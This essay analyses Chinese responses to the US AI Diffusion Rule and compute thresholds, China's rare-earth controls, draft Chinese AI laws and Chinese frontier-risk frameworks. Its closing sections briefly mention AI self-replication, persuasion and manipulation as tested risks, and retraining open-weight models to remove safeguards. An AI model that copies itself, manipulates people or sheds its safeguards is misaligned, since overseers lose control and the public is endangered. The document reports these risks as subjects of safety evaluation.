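Neither spokesperson mentioned 10^26 operations. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson came close by objecting to the control on model parameters, which Perkins Coie explained applied to closed models above that figure. But in both English versions of the statement, from Global Times and in Xinhua's *Ministry: China firmly opposes US restrictions on AI exports* (2025), the spokesperson complained about export restrictions and did not discuss where BIS had set the threshold or mention the duty to report training runs.

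### Older language and the new charge

Guo took the phrase "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy" from President Xi Jinping, and the ministry's transcript puts it in quotation marks. Eight weeks earlier, on 18 November 2024, Xi said in his speech to the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro, *Working Together for a Fair and Equitable Global Governance System* (Xi 2024), that AI should be "for all, not a game of the rich countries and the wealthy".

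Xi's speech in Rio was about reforming international institutions, not export controls. He spent most of it on matters such as voting shares at the World Bank and the World Trade Organization's broken system for settling disputes. AI took up a few sentences in the fourth of his five proposals, and he named no country as an offender. Elsewhere in the speech, he made a general appeal for an "open, inclusive, and nondiscriminatory environment" for economic cooperation. In Beijing, Guo used almost the same words about AI to accuse the United States over a particular rule.

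The principle behind the accusation was older. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), Xi announced a set of proposals for international AI policy on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of countries linked to China's overseas infrastructure programme. China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023), a week before Biden signed his executive order.

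The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) declared that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", as well as technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. The initiative came out 15 months before BIS published its country groups, so its more likely target was the chip controls that the United States had imposed on China in October 2022. Chinese diplomats therefore already had a principle they could use to condemn the tiers when BIS published them.

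The same document recommends "tiered and category-based management" of AI, based on the risk level of the system. Beijing thus objected to sorting countries into tiers, but not, in principle, to sorting AI systems that way and applying stricter rules to the more dangerous ones. A reporting threshold based on the size of a training run is a crude way of sorting systems by risk, which may help explain why Chinese officials never attacked the one in Biden's order, though none of them has given this as a reason.

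#### The right to development

Guo's "right to make their own progress" is a version of the right to development, which the UN General Assembly proclaimed in a non-binding declaration in 1986, with only the United States voting against it. Under the declaration, the right belongs to every person and all peoples, but Chinese officials usually speak of it as a right of countries. The government's 2023 initiative, for example, claimed equal rights to AI for every state.

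People dispute what such a right requires of other governments. On a narrow reading, they must not obstruct a country's progress. The United States would then be free to refuse to sell its own goods, since no country has to supply another. But the Diffusion Rule also let Washington forbid a factory in Taiwan from selling chips to a buyer in Brazil, which looks much more like obstruction. American officials could reply that the factory relied on American technology and so had to accept conditions on its use.

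On a broader reading, the right requires technologically advanced countries to share their technology. A plain refusal to export would then violate it, but so would many Chinese refusals. Guo's wording, about countries making "their own" progress, fits the narrow reading better. If he meant the narrow reading, his argument depends heavily on the extraterritorial jurisdiction that the Commerce Ministry had attacked the day before.

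#### Which words were new

Much of what the ministries said was routine. Wang Wenbin had already accused other governments in 2023 of overstretching national security, and the Commerce Ministry made the same accusation against the Netherlands in October 2025 over its intervention in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. Pekingnology's newsletter post *MOFCOM's Q&A today on Bessent, Greer, APEC talks, Nexperia, etc* (2025) reproduces remarks in which the ministry makes the accusation against two governments. Guo's appeal for no walls and no decoupling resembles Wang's reply on cloud computing in January 2024, and Mao Ning had already described chip controls as harmful to developing countries that month. These phrases show that Beijing disapproved of the Diffusion Rule, but they don't describe what the rule contained.

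Chinese officials made a new charge, that the United States had ranked the world's countries by their closeness to Washington. Under earlier controls, they could mainly complain about what Washington denied to China and a limited number of other destinations. BIS had now published a list of favoured partners and a quota for most other countries, which gave Chinese officials a specific grievance to raise with more than a hundred governments.

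Guo also described China as the alternative. He pointed to the 2023 initiative, to a UN resolution China had promoted on helping countries build AI capacity, and to a "group of friends" at the UN with the same purpose. These diplomatic and training efforts would not have replaced the chips that a country lost under an American cap.

### China's rare-earth controls

Nine months after condemning the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Ministry issued rare-earth export controls that also applied to goods made abroad. Rare earths are 17 metals used in powerful magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's newsletter article *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

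The main measure was the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), published on 9 October 2025. Companies outside mainland China would need a Chinese permit before exporting to another foreign country:

- foreign-made magnets, sputtering targets (the source material for thin metal films, including those on chips) and parts containing them, if specified Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the item's value;
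- listed rare-earth items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, smelting, magnet-making or recycling;
- listed items that originally came from China.

A German company selling a $200 motor part to a customer in Mexico would have needed Beijing's permission if the magnet in it contained 20 cents' worth of the specified metals from China. The ministry would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users, to companies on its control lists and to subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips (logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller, and memory chips with at least 256 layers) and for AI research with potential military uses. Beijing thus used controls on materials to claim some influence over the supply chain for the same kind of hardware that BIS had tried to ration.

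Chinese law already allowed extraterritorial controls, but Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* (2025) identified the rare-earth notice as the first practical use of the relevant article. *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), by the American law firm Jones Day, likewise described it as China's first extraterritorial control on foreign-made rare-earth goods.

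#### Beijing's justification

The ministry gave reasons much like those BIS had given for chips. In remarks reproduced in CLS Fintech's *The Scope of Rare Earth Items Subject to This Round of Controls* (2025), its spokesperson alleged that foreign organisations had passed Chinese rare earths to military users, endangering China's security and undermining efforts to stop the spread of weapons. They called controls on items with both civilian and military uses a common international practice and promised permits for applications that met the rules.

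After President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff in response to China's export controls, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of a "double standard". In *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on China's Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* (2025), the ministry's spokesperson said the controls were "not export bans". The spokesperson said that the American control list had more than 3,000 items, compared with about 900 on China's, and that the United States in some cases applied a 0 per cent threshold, claiming jurisdiction over foreign goods with any controlled American content. The spokesperson also repeated the January charges about overstretched national security and long-arm jurisdiction, while defending a Chinese rule that itself applied abroad.

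The 0 per cent threshold is a fair reply to anyone who treats China's 0.1 per cent as uniquely intrusive. The count of listed items is a weak comparison, because a single entry can cover one chemical or every advanced AI chip. After calling the controls normal practice, the ministry could no longer object in principle to regulating foreign-made goods for security reasons, but it could still argue that the United States does so too widely or for bad reasons.

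#### How far the parallel holds

The Chinese controls closely resemble the American ones in legal method. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) compared the Chinese terms to two American rules that extend controls to foreign goods, one based on the goods' content and the other on the technology used to make them. It found the Chinese controls broader in one respect, because they covered a wide range of commercial goods regardless of any security application. In January, the Commerce Ministry had complained that the Diffusion Rule obstructed third parties' trade with China, but its own notice would have obstructed sales between third parties in which no Chinese company took part, such as the German company's sale to its Mexican customer. The notice is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 initiative's opposition to monopolies and coercive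 measures that disrupt the AI supply chain.

The Foreign Ministry's complaint about tiers holds up better in the comparison. The notice contains no list of favoured countries and no national quotas, and a buyer's government did not have to align its policies with Beijing's for the buyer to obtain a permit. Officials could have favoured friendly countries when deciding individual applications, but the published terms did not provide for this. On 16 October, in answers that Pekingnology reproduced, the ministry maintained that the controls were not aimed at any particular country.

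However, China was already singling out one country when Guo called for "connectivity and equality instead of building walls". A 2024 notice, described in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), generally prohibited exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. The ban did not divide the whole world into groups, and Chinese officials could describe it as retaliation against a country that had restricted sales to China first.

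The rare-earth controls weaken the Commerce Ministry's position as a statement of principle, because the ministry soon adopted the kind of jurisdiction it had condemned. They do much less to weaken Guo's factual claim that Washington made political alignment a condition of the best access to chips, since that claim rests on what BIS and the White House wrote, not on China's own conduct.

#### Current status

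The clauses on foreign-made goods have never taken effect. The ministry had planned to apply them from 1 December 2025, but it suspended the whole notice on 7 November, after Xi and Trump met in South Korea. By then, the clause on re-exporting Chinese items had been in force for about four weeks. According to Jones Day's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule China Pauses Rare Earth Export Controls* (2025), the United States in exchange paused its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which had extended American restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing's willingness to trade the controls away suggests that it valued them as leverage as well as for preventing military diversion.

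The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. A day earlier, the ministry extended it to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. Global Rift says that separate licensing requirements from April 2025 for exports of seven rare earths from China remain in force. China has also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 January 2027, but its ban on exporting items with military uses to American military users still applies.

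## How Chinese analysts explained the Diffusion Rule in early 2025

In the Diffusion Rule's first week, Chinese commentators explained it as Washington organising its allies to contain China, and as Washington damaging its own chip industry and sending customers to Chinese suppliers. Newspapers often printed both explanations in the same article, although they were somewhat at odds, since a rule that could not work could not create a lasting hierarchy in computing power.

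### Containment through allies

On 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued the rule, Ma Jihua told Global Times that Washington was rallying its allies into a "small circle" aimed at containing China. The newspaper introduced him as a veteran observer of the telecoms industry and did not name an institution.

Ma did not explain how the circle would work. One possible mechanism is that, in addition to losing a source of chips, Chinese firms would have lost potential customers because the rule banned Chinese hardware at validated companies.

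The weak part of the claim is that Washington was "rallying" its allies. BIS wrote the rule itself and changed very little for the top tier, so the allies gained almost nothing new from it, and some of their representatives protested. *New Rules Of American AI Export Control* (2025), from the Chinese chip-industry outlet ijiwei, relayed a joint statement by two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, who were worried about the limits on some EU members and called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier.

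An ijiwei article went further than Ma. Citing unnamed analysts, it described an American attempt to divide the world by access to the latest computing power and build a new AI order centred on the United States. No other known Chinese commentary from that week comes so close to describing a compute hierarchy. The English version is a rough machine translation, so its wording is unreliable. It also wrongly puts Singapore in the top tier instead of the middle one.

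### Self-defeat

Ma made the second argument in the same interview. He said that because American chipmakers sell to the whole world, exempting a few allies would not save them from a smaller market and falling sales. Dividing the market artificially, he said, was "tantamount to handing over the market to others". He added that caps were unlikely to limit Chinese AI because Chinese telecoms operators and some computing centres already used domestic chips almost entirely. However, the caps applied to other countries and affected China mainly by making it harder to buy or rent chips through those countries.

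Lü Xiang, a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also predicted that the rule would be self-defeating. Wang and Zhang (2025) quoted him in the Global Times article *China lambasts Biden administration's new AI rules* as saying that the restrictions would "backfire on US companies such as Nvidia" because the Chinese market for AI applications was enormous. His argument is stronger against the earlier chip controls than against the Diffusion Rule, which barely changed what Nvidia could sell in China. Lü did not mention a circle of allies in the article.

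Fan (2025) quoted two more experts in the China Daily article *US export control on AI tech draws criticism*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, thought the rule was meant to separate the United States further from China in high technology. He expected it to slow American progress in AI too, because the two countries led the field and damage to their exchanges would hurt the whole industry. Xiang Ligang, who heads a telecoms industry association in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, predicted that the controls would push Chinese companies to spend more on research and make their own breakthroughs.

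Much of the evidence that the rule would defeat itself came from American companies. In the business magazine Caixin Weekly, Du and Liu (2025), *China's Response to the U.S. Expansion of Chip Restrictions*, reported a warning from the software and cloud company Oracle that the rule would shrink American firms' global chip market by 80 per cent and hand it to China. Oracle and Nvidia knew their markets, but they were also lobbying against a rule that would cost them money. ijiwei reported a less dramatic estimate from Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, that about half of the chips ended up in countries the rule would restrict. Even that overstates the likely loss, because the rule limited sales to most of those countries without ending them. China Daily returned to the subject on 20 January with Zhu (2025), *US' AI export curbs dubbed unworkable*, in which the critics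 were again American.

A second problem is that a Brazilian buyer who reaches an American cap can turn to China only if a Chinese company can deliver comparable chips in quantity. In February 2025, analysts at MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, judged that the United States still held "most of the cards", with Nvidia dominating the market for high-end chips and its Chinese rivals struggling to catch up. Du and Liu themselves discussed G42, an AI firm in the United Arab Emirates that had already faced a choice between American and Chinese technology. G42 came under American scrutiny in January 2024 over its Chinese connections. It sold about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, agreed to remove Chinese equipment and took $1.5 billion from Microsoft. That was the opposite of what Ma predicted, though G42 is wealthy and has close ties to Washington, so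 its decision proves little about the rest of the middle tier.

Share prices are also inconclusive. Nvidia's stock fell by more than 10 per cent in the week after the announcement, and shares in leading Chinese chipmakers rose by more than 10 per cent during trading on 17 January. But the day before, China's Commerce Ministry had threatened trade investigations over American chip subsidies, which gave investors a separate reason to buy Chinese chip stocks.

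### Short-term cost and long-term effect

The containment and self-defeat explanations do not strictly contradict each other, since Washington could have wanted to contain other countries and still adopted a rule that would backfire. They conflict when someone argues that the rule would actually hold other countries in a fixed rank. China Daily's video *Tech war heats up!* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Ge, 2025) came close to raising this problem. It described a world divided into three tiers of access, suggested that the rule could hand the future of AI to Chinese innovators, and asked whether Washington was securing its lead or "sinking its own chances".

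A few speakers reconciled the two by distinguishing short-term effects from long-term ones. Lü accepted that the restrictions might slow China in some areas but thought it would eventually catch up or take the lead, perhaps because competition would shift to a different kind of technology. Hu Ming, deputy general manager of a data company that carries the name of the state-owned construction group CCCC, told Global Times that the rule was likely to cause temporary disruption and then spur self-reliance. A chip executive in Guangzhou, whom Wang and Zhang identified only as Zhou, also played down the long-term effect but advised Chinese firms to look at the American moves objectively and adjust.

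On this view, the hierarchy is real but temporary. The position is coherent, and more candid than Ma's about the harm American controls could do. But nobody said how long "temporary" meant, so almost any outcome would fit the prediction. A one-year delay would be a nuisance, while a ten-year delay might let American companies establish their products across most of the world before Chinese rivals arrived.

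The evidence for catching up was also thin. Hu pointed to China's many uses for AI, which give companies data and practical experience but do not replace chips. Wang and Zhang cited the Tianjin chipmaker Phytium as an example of progress and said it had sold more than ten million graphics processors, the type of chip used to train AI, but later in the same sentence they called the products CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in every computer. Phytium is known for CPUs, and selling ten million of those is weak evidence that China can replace Nvidia.

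Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had drawn a similar distinction more carefully on 14 January. He argued that America's lead in AI computing power would be hard to weaken in the short term, but that over a longer period excessive control could make some countries distrust American technology and join another ecosystem, such as China's. Heim described a risk that Washington could reduce by striking a better balance, whereas Lü and Hu predicted an outcome. CISS at Tsinghua University made Heim's argument available to Chinese readers in its digest *海外信息专报* (2025).

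### How close the speakers were to the state

None of the people quoted in the party and state press was fully independent. China Daily belongs to the party's publicity department and, like Global Times, printed its experts' comments alongside official condemnations of the rule. Lü's academy answers to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zhou Mi's institute belongs to the Commerce Ministry, which shared his view that the rule would damage the world economy. Hu and the Guangzhou executive worked in industries that stood to gain from a drive for domestic chips.

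Six similar quotations should therefore not count as six separate confirmations, though the arguments may still be right. Lü's and Hu's concessions about a slowdown show that speakers had some room to depart from the most triumphant line. Pairing the two explanations may also have suited the newspapers, since the containment explanation gives readers at home a grievance and the self-defeat explanation reassures them that it will pass. This is an inference from what the newspapers printed, as no editor has explained the choice.

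Caixin operates under Chinese censorship but is more independent of the government. It is a commercial publisher known for investigative reporting, and in 2021 China's internet regulator dropped it from the list of outlets whose news other websites may reprint. Its reporters Du and Liu nonetheless reached a conclusion close to Ma's. According to the AI-generated English digest of their article, the controls could harm American industry more than China and drive other countries towards Chinese partners.

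Caixin's account of China's preparations was more specific than anything in the party press. On 24 January, it ran the headline *China Was Ready for Biden's 11th-Hour Tech Export Rules* (2025). The previous week, Du and Liu had described how Huawei and telecoms operators such as China Mobile promoted domestic AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, and how Chinese computing centres were using a growing share of domestic equipment. According to a photo caption with their article, this resulted from three consecutive rounds of chip sanctions under Biden, which had gradually made "domestic substitution" a firm consensus. China was ready in the sense that it had substitutes, though not necessarily ones as good as Nvidia's chips or plentiful enough to supply the countries under American caps.

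### What closer readers reported about the caps and the weights

The experts in the newspapers discussed the rule in general terms, and none of them mentioned model weights. Caixin's Du Zhihang (2025), in *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips*, drew on BIS's 168 pages of provisions to report the agency's reasoning that exporting advanced AI anywhere outside the United States, even to a customer in an allied country, raised the risk of its reaching countries such as China. Ma described US allies as partners in containment, but in the reasoning Du reported, they were also places from which technology could leak.

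Two institutions prepared material for specialists. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua, a public university, summarised American commentary in its digest of 16–17 January without adding its own opinion. CCID, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, produced *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), an abridged translation of the rule's explanatory text. A copy is on a Commerce Ministry server. The distribution list covers the industry ministry's leaders and departments, local industry authorities, research institutes and trade associations. The translator's only comment is in a short introductory note, where he or she hopes the text will help the relevant Chinese departments. CCID dated the issue 19 May 2025, six days after Washington announced it was dropping the rule.

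These sources differ considerably in what they contain about the numbers. TPP is the rule's measure of chip performance.

| Source | Country cap for 2025–2027 | Validated company's allocation, per country | Threshold for closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caixin's AI-generated digest | 7.9 billion TPP, or about 50,000 chips | 50.64 billion TPP | No figure |
| ijiwei | About 50,000 chips | No figure | More than 10^26 operations |
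| CCID | No figure | 633 million TPP, rising to 5.064 billion | More than 10^26 operations |
| CISS | No figure | No figure | Wrongly described as an amount of training data |

Both TPP figures in the digest attached to Caixin's *How New U.S. AI Export Controls Will Work* (2025) are ten times too high. ArentFox Schiff's legal alert *The Parting Blow* confirms that the country cap was 790 million. The likely cause is that the Chinese unit *yi* (亿), which means a hundred million, was mistranslated as "billion". The error would make the rule look far more generous than it was if the digest did not also give the correct chip count beside it.

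CCID's translation omits the default country cap, and this omission matters more for the question of hierarchy. The translation includes the full quarterly schedule for validated companies, whose allocation grew by 316.5 million TPP a quarter until early 2026 and by 791.25 million a quarter after that. Each later increase, for one company in one country, was slightly larger than the default cap for an entire country over three years. An official with only the translation could not have noticed this. The gap between a country with validated companies and one without them is among the strongest evidence that the rule would have produced a ranking, and no Chinese analyst is known to have pointed it out.

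Technical readers noticed that the rule's controls on model weights directly affected Chinese companies. Du warned in a headline of limits on training AI models overseas, and ijiwei saw a more immediate legal risk for Chinese firms that trained large models abroad. If a Chinese company had rented controlled chips in Malaysia and trained a closed model there with more than 10^26 operations, American law would have covered the finished weights. The company would have needed permission from BIS to bring its own model back to China, and BIS would normally have refused.

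Two further provisions in CCID's translation made this hard to avoid. The count of operations included later training, such as fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with additional data), but not collecting and preparing the data. And a company could not free a controlled model from the controls by training it further on chips outside the American control list. BIS also told cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign when the American subsidiary of a firm based outside the top tier used a US cloud to train such a model. The provider was to suspect that the weights would go to the foreign parent, and could be liable for helping to break the rule if they did.

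ijiwei is the only Chinese source known from the first week that gives the figure of 10^26. Its writers reported it as a compliance problem. Neither they nor CCID's translator objected to the use of a compute threshold as such, much as Chinese commentators had let the same number pass in the 2023 order.

### Winning the countries in the middle

In September 2025, four months after Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, a university journal published an essay by Di Dongsheng that turned the self-defeat argument into a plan. The essay does not mention the rule. Di is deputy dean of the School of International Studies at Renmin University in Beijing and has frequent exchanges with officials at the foreign and industry ministries and the state planning commission. The newsletter Sinification published the essay in English.

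In *China's AI Strategy*, Di wrote that American chip sanctions were badly designed, because they had failed to hold China back and had instead led to an alternative domestic supply chain. He said the two countries had reached a stalemate in chips and expected China to go on the offensive within five years. Like Lü, he granted that the United States was still slightly ahead in AI. He also acknowledged that China was relatively weak in computing power, but thought this had pushed its engineers towards better algorithms, and gave the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as his main example.

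Di expected the more than six billion people outside both countries to decide the contest. Whichever side's AI gathered data and revenue from them would improve faster. He therefore urged Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI in "intermediate countries", with a "land-grabbing" mentality and "even at a loss if necessary". He expected free open-source models to attract foreign developers. He compared this to Mao Zedong's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside.

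Di's plan exposes a weakness in the January commentary. Ma had described Washington as handing over the world market, but Di thought China would have to pay for it, which suggests he did not expect American restrictions alone to bring in customers. His reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the Foreign Ministry's promise of an open and equal AI order. A developing country that adopted subsidised Chinese systems under diplomatic pressure would escape an American quota but become dependent on China instead, and Di presents that dependence as the way for China to win.

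## Chinese experts who accept compute thresholds for safety

Chinese commentators did not object to the threshold of 10^26 operations in either American rule, but their silence is weak evidence of agreement. Proposals by Chinese lawyers and scientists for China itself are better evidence. In March 2024, a team of legal scholars drafting a national AI law and a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing both recommended extra requirements for AI models above a certain level of compute, though neither group specified the level. The main Chinese framework for frontier AI risks, in use since 2025, relies on tests of what a model can do, but contains no argument against measuring compute.

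### The scholars' draft law

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, proposed a category of "critical AI" with heavier duties than other systems. Six of the seven drafters worked at universities and the seventh at CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry. Article 50 puts four kinds of AI in the category:

- AI used in critical infrastructure;
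- AI with a significant effect on a person's life, freedom or dignity;
- foundation models whose compute, number of parameters and scale of use reach "a certain level";
- anything that other laws and regulations add.

The authorities would identify critical AI themselves and publish the results. A provider would then have seven working days to register on a national platform. Developers and providers would have to set up a security management body, assess risks at least once a year, report to the regulator and keep an emergency plan. Officials could also inspect and test at random. Biden's order did not provide for inspections.

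The wording is unclear about whether a model must be large by all three measures. If so, a model still in training would not be covered, because it has no users yet, whereas the US requirement covered both current and planned training runs.

The draft also has features that Chinese officials criticise in American rules. Article 2 applies the law to AI activities outside mainland China that may affect the country's national security or public interest. Article 51 requires developers, providers and users of critical AI to prioritise "secure and trustworthy" equipment, which could favour Chinese suppliers. But the draft does not rank countries, and its compute criterion would apply to a model regardless of where its developer came from.

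Zhang Linghan, a leading drafter of the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, was one of two Chinese experts on the UN's advisory body on AI. Zhang told Global Times that the proposal showed China's "wisdom in AI governance" internationally. CSET lists the draft as proposed but not enacted, and it has no legal force.

A rival group of scholars drafted *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, which bases licensing and registration on a negative list of the kinds of AI that need special permission. Such a list can work without a compute threshold. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) called the Model Law centralised and precautionary and the draft by Zhang's group flexible and tiered, though two of the people making this comparison had worked on the Model Law. Chinese lawyers therefore saw the compute criterion as a respectable option but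 had not agreed to adopt it.

### What the scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western researchers draft joint statements. Two of the four founders are Chinese. Andrew Yao is a computer scientist at Tsinghua and a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of the internet company Baidu who also teaches at Tsinghua. The first statement, IDAIS (2023), came out on 31 October 2023, the day after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The thresholds in the statements have changed over time.

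| Meeting | Type of threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Capability | Mandatory registration of models, including open-source copies |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Compute or capability | Domestic registration of models and training runs |
| Venice, September 2024 | Capability | A detailed safety case, which independent experts might have to approve before further training |
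| London, April 2026 | Capability in cyberattacks | Testing before release, and a delay where necessary |

The Beijing meeting produced the clearest Chinese endorsement of a compute threshold. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called on governments to "immediately implement" registration for models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". It gave the same reason as the American order, that governments needed to know about the most advanced AI within their borders, but also asked for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", which the American reporting requirement did not provide.

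Compute also appears in two of the statements that use capability thresholds. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres, much as the American order required owners of large clusters to report them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, anticipates that states might one day check one another's "declarations of significant training runs", possibly with mechanisms built into AI chips. Its signatories did not define "significant", but compute is the usual measure of a run's size.

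The signatories listed in IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* give the Beijing statement some weight. By signing, Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, endorsed a registration duty that could have applied to their own companies. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, whom the Carnegie Endowment calls an important external adviser to the State Council, also signed. The organisers reported that Chinese officials who met the scientists the next day "expressed enthusiasm".

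The organisers reported that enthusiasm, and it was for the whole statement, which is mostly about red lines such as AI systems copying themselves. Signatories may also have accepted the wording without having proposed it. Even so, people who saw compute thresholds as an American tool for dominating others would probably not have signed a call for one five months after Biden's order.

The Beijing signatories accepted some pressure on countries too. They wanted access to global markets to depend on whether a country's AI regulations met common standards, "as determined by an international audit". A country that refused could have been shut out, but any country could have qualified by changing its regulations. Under the Diffusion Rule, by contrast, Washington set the conditions and judged who met them.

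By April 2026, the scientists' concern had shifted to particular dangers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the London statement in Chinese and English. The statement contains no compute threshold. Its signatories, again including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, expected small groups to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on a level of cyber capability that would trigger tests and delayed release. They also wanted a legal agreement to back this up, because they thought voluntary promises were not enough.

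### Triggers in Chinese risk frameworks

None of the known commentary on the three versions of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework describes a duty that begins at a given amount of training compute. The Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet regulator, had version 1.0 released on 9 September 2024, by coincidence the same day that BIS proposed its permanent reporting rule. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described that version as a governance "toolbox" and not a new hard law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced version 2.0 to two bodies under the same regulator, the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency centre. Version 3.0 followed in 2026.

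TC260's other work suggests an interest in how people use AI. Its priorities for 2026 include classifying AI applications by security, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The classification of an application, such as a medical chatbot, need not depend on how much compute went into the model behind it.

Zhou Bowen, who heads TC260's new AI safety group, also directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory and Concordia AI developed a more precise framework with red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which give early warning. The idea appears in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper from the laboratory arguing that safety should advance in step with capability. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing. The Venice scientists, two of whom worked at the laboratory, had proposed nearly the same arrangement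 three months before the paper.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 Chinese, American and European models. Researchers tested them for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication, and sorted the results into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
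- **Yellow:** the developer must strengthen safeguards and control deployment.
- **Red:** the developer must suspend development or deployment until the risk falls.

No model reached the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. In February 2026, the laboratory published an updated assessment, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues).

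Training compute played no part in assigning the zones. It would have been hard to use because the researchers could not even give parameter counts for the American companies' closed models. They could still test those models by asking questions and setting tasks, but such tests are possible only once a model exists, whereas a compute threshold can alert a government months earlier.

Most recently, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adapted the red and yellow lines to open-weight models. Concordia AI wrote it with Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. Because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model or monitor its use, the framework recommends treating it as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. That judgment also depends on where people might deploy the model, who might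 misuse it and how well society could cope.

In this framework, compute matters mainly as a resource that attackers need. Ordinary users can only run models that others have prepared, while a well-funded group has enough machines to retrain a large model and remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues set no limit on model size, but they advise developers to consider it before training, because evidence suggests that removing safeguards adds more danger when the model is larger.

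### Why training compute is a poor measure of danger

The technical case against compute thresholds is that two models trained with the same amount of compute can pose very different risks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a Western paper broadly sympathetic to such thresholds, calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for risk". Some small models pose risks that some large ones do not, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A model can also perform better by using more compute when it answers a question, usually called inference-time compute, which does not add to the training total.

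No Chinese author is known to have used this argument against the American reporting threshold, but Chinese researchers have published data that support it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary school pupils. Qwen-3-8b, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 56.7 per cent when it could reason step by step before answering and 20 per cent when it had to answer directly, with the same training compute. Llama-3.1-405b, a model from the American company Meta with about fifty times as many parameters, scored 30 per cent.

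A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the difference in training compute. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen-3 models, and Meta about 15.6 trillion for the Llama model:

Qwen-3-8b: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 operations

Llama-3.1-405b: 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

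Alibaba's small model did better than Llama at mathematics with less than a twentieth of the compute. The US threshold would have had to be about sixty times lower to cover it. The comparison somewhat overstates the small model's efficiency, because Alibaba trained it partly on the output of larger models and the compute figure excludes their training. Llama also did better on one of the laboratory's three coding tests. Skill at contest mathematics is not dangerous in itself, so the result is more direct evidence against compute as a measure of ability than as a measure of risk.

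Tse and colleagues come closest to a Chinese version of the objection, though they do not mention compute thresholds. They argue that evaluators should judge an open model by the most a capable attacker could make it do with further training, and that a model acceptable in a well-defended society may be unacceptable in a vulnerable one. A single number fixed before training cannot reflect either later modification or a society's defenses.

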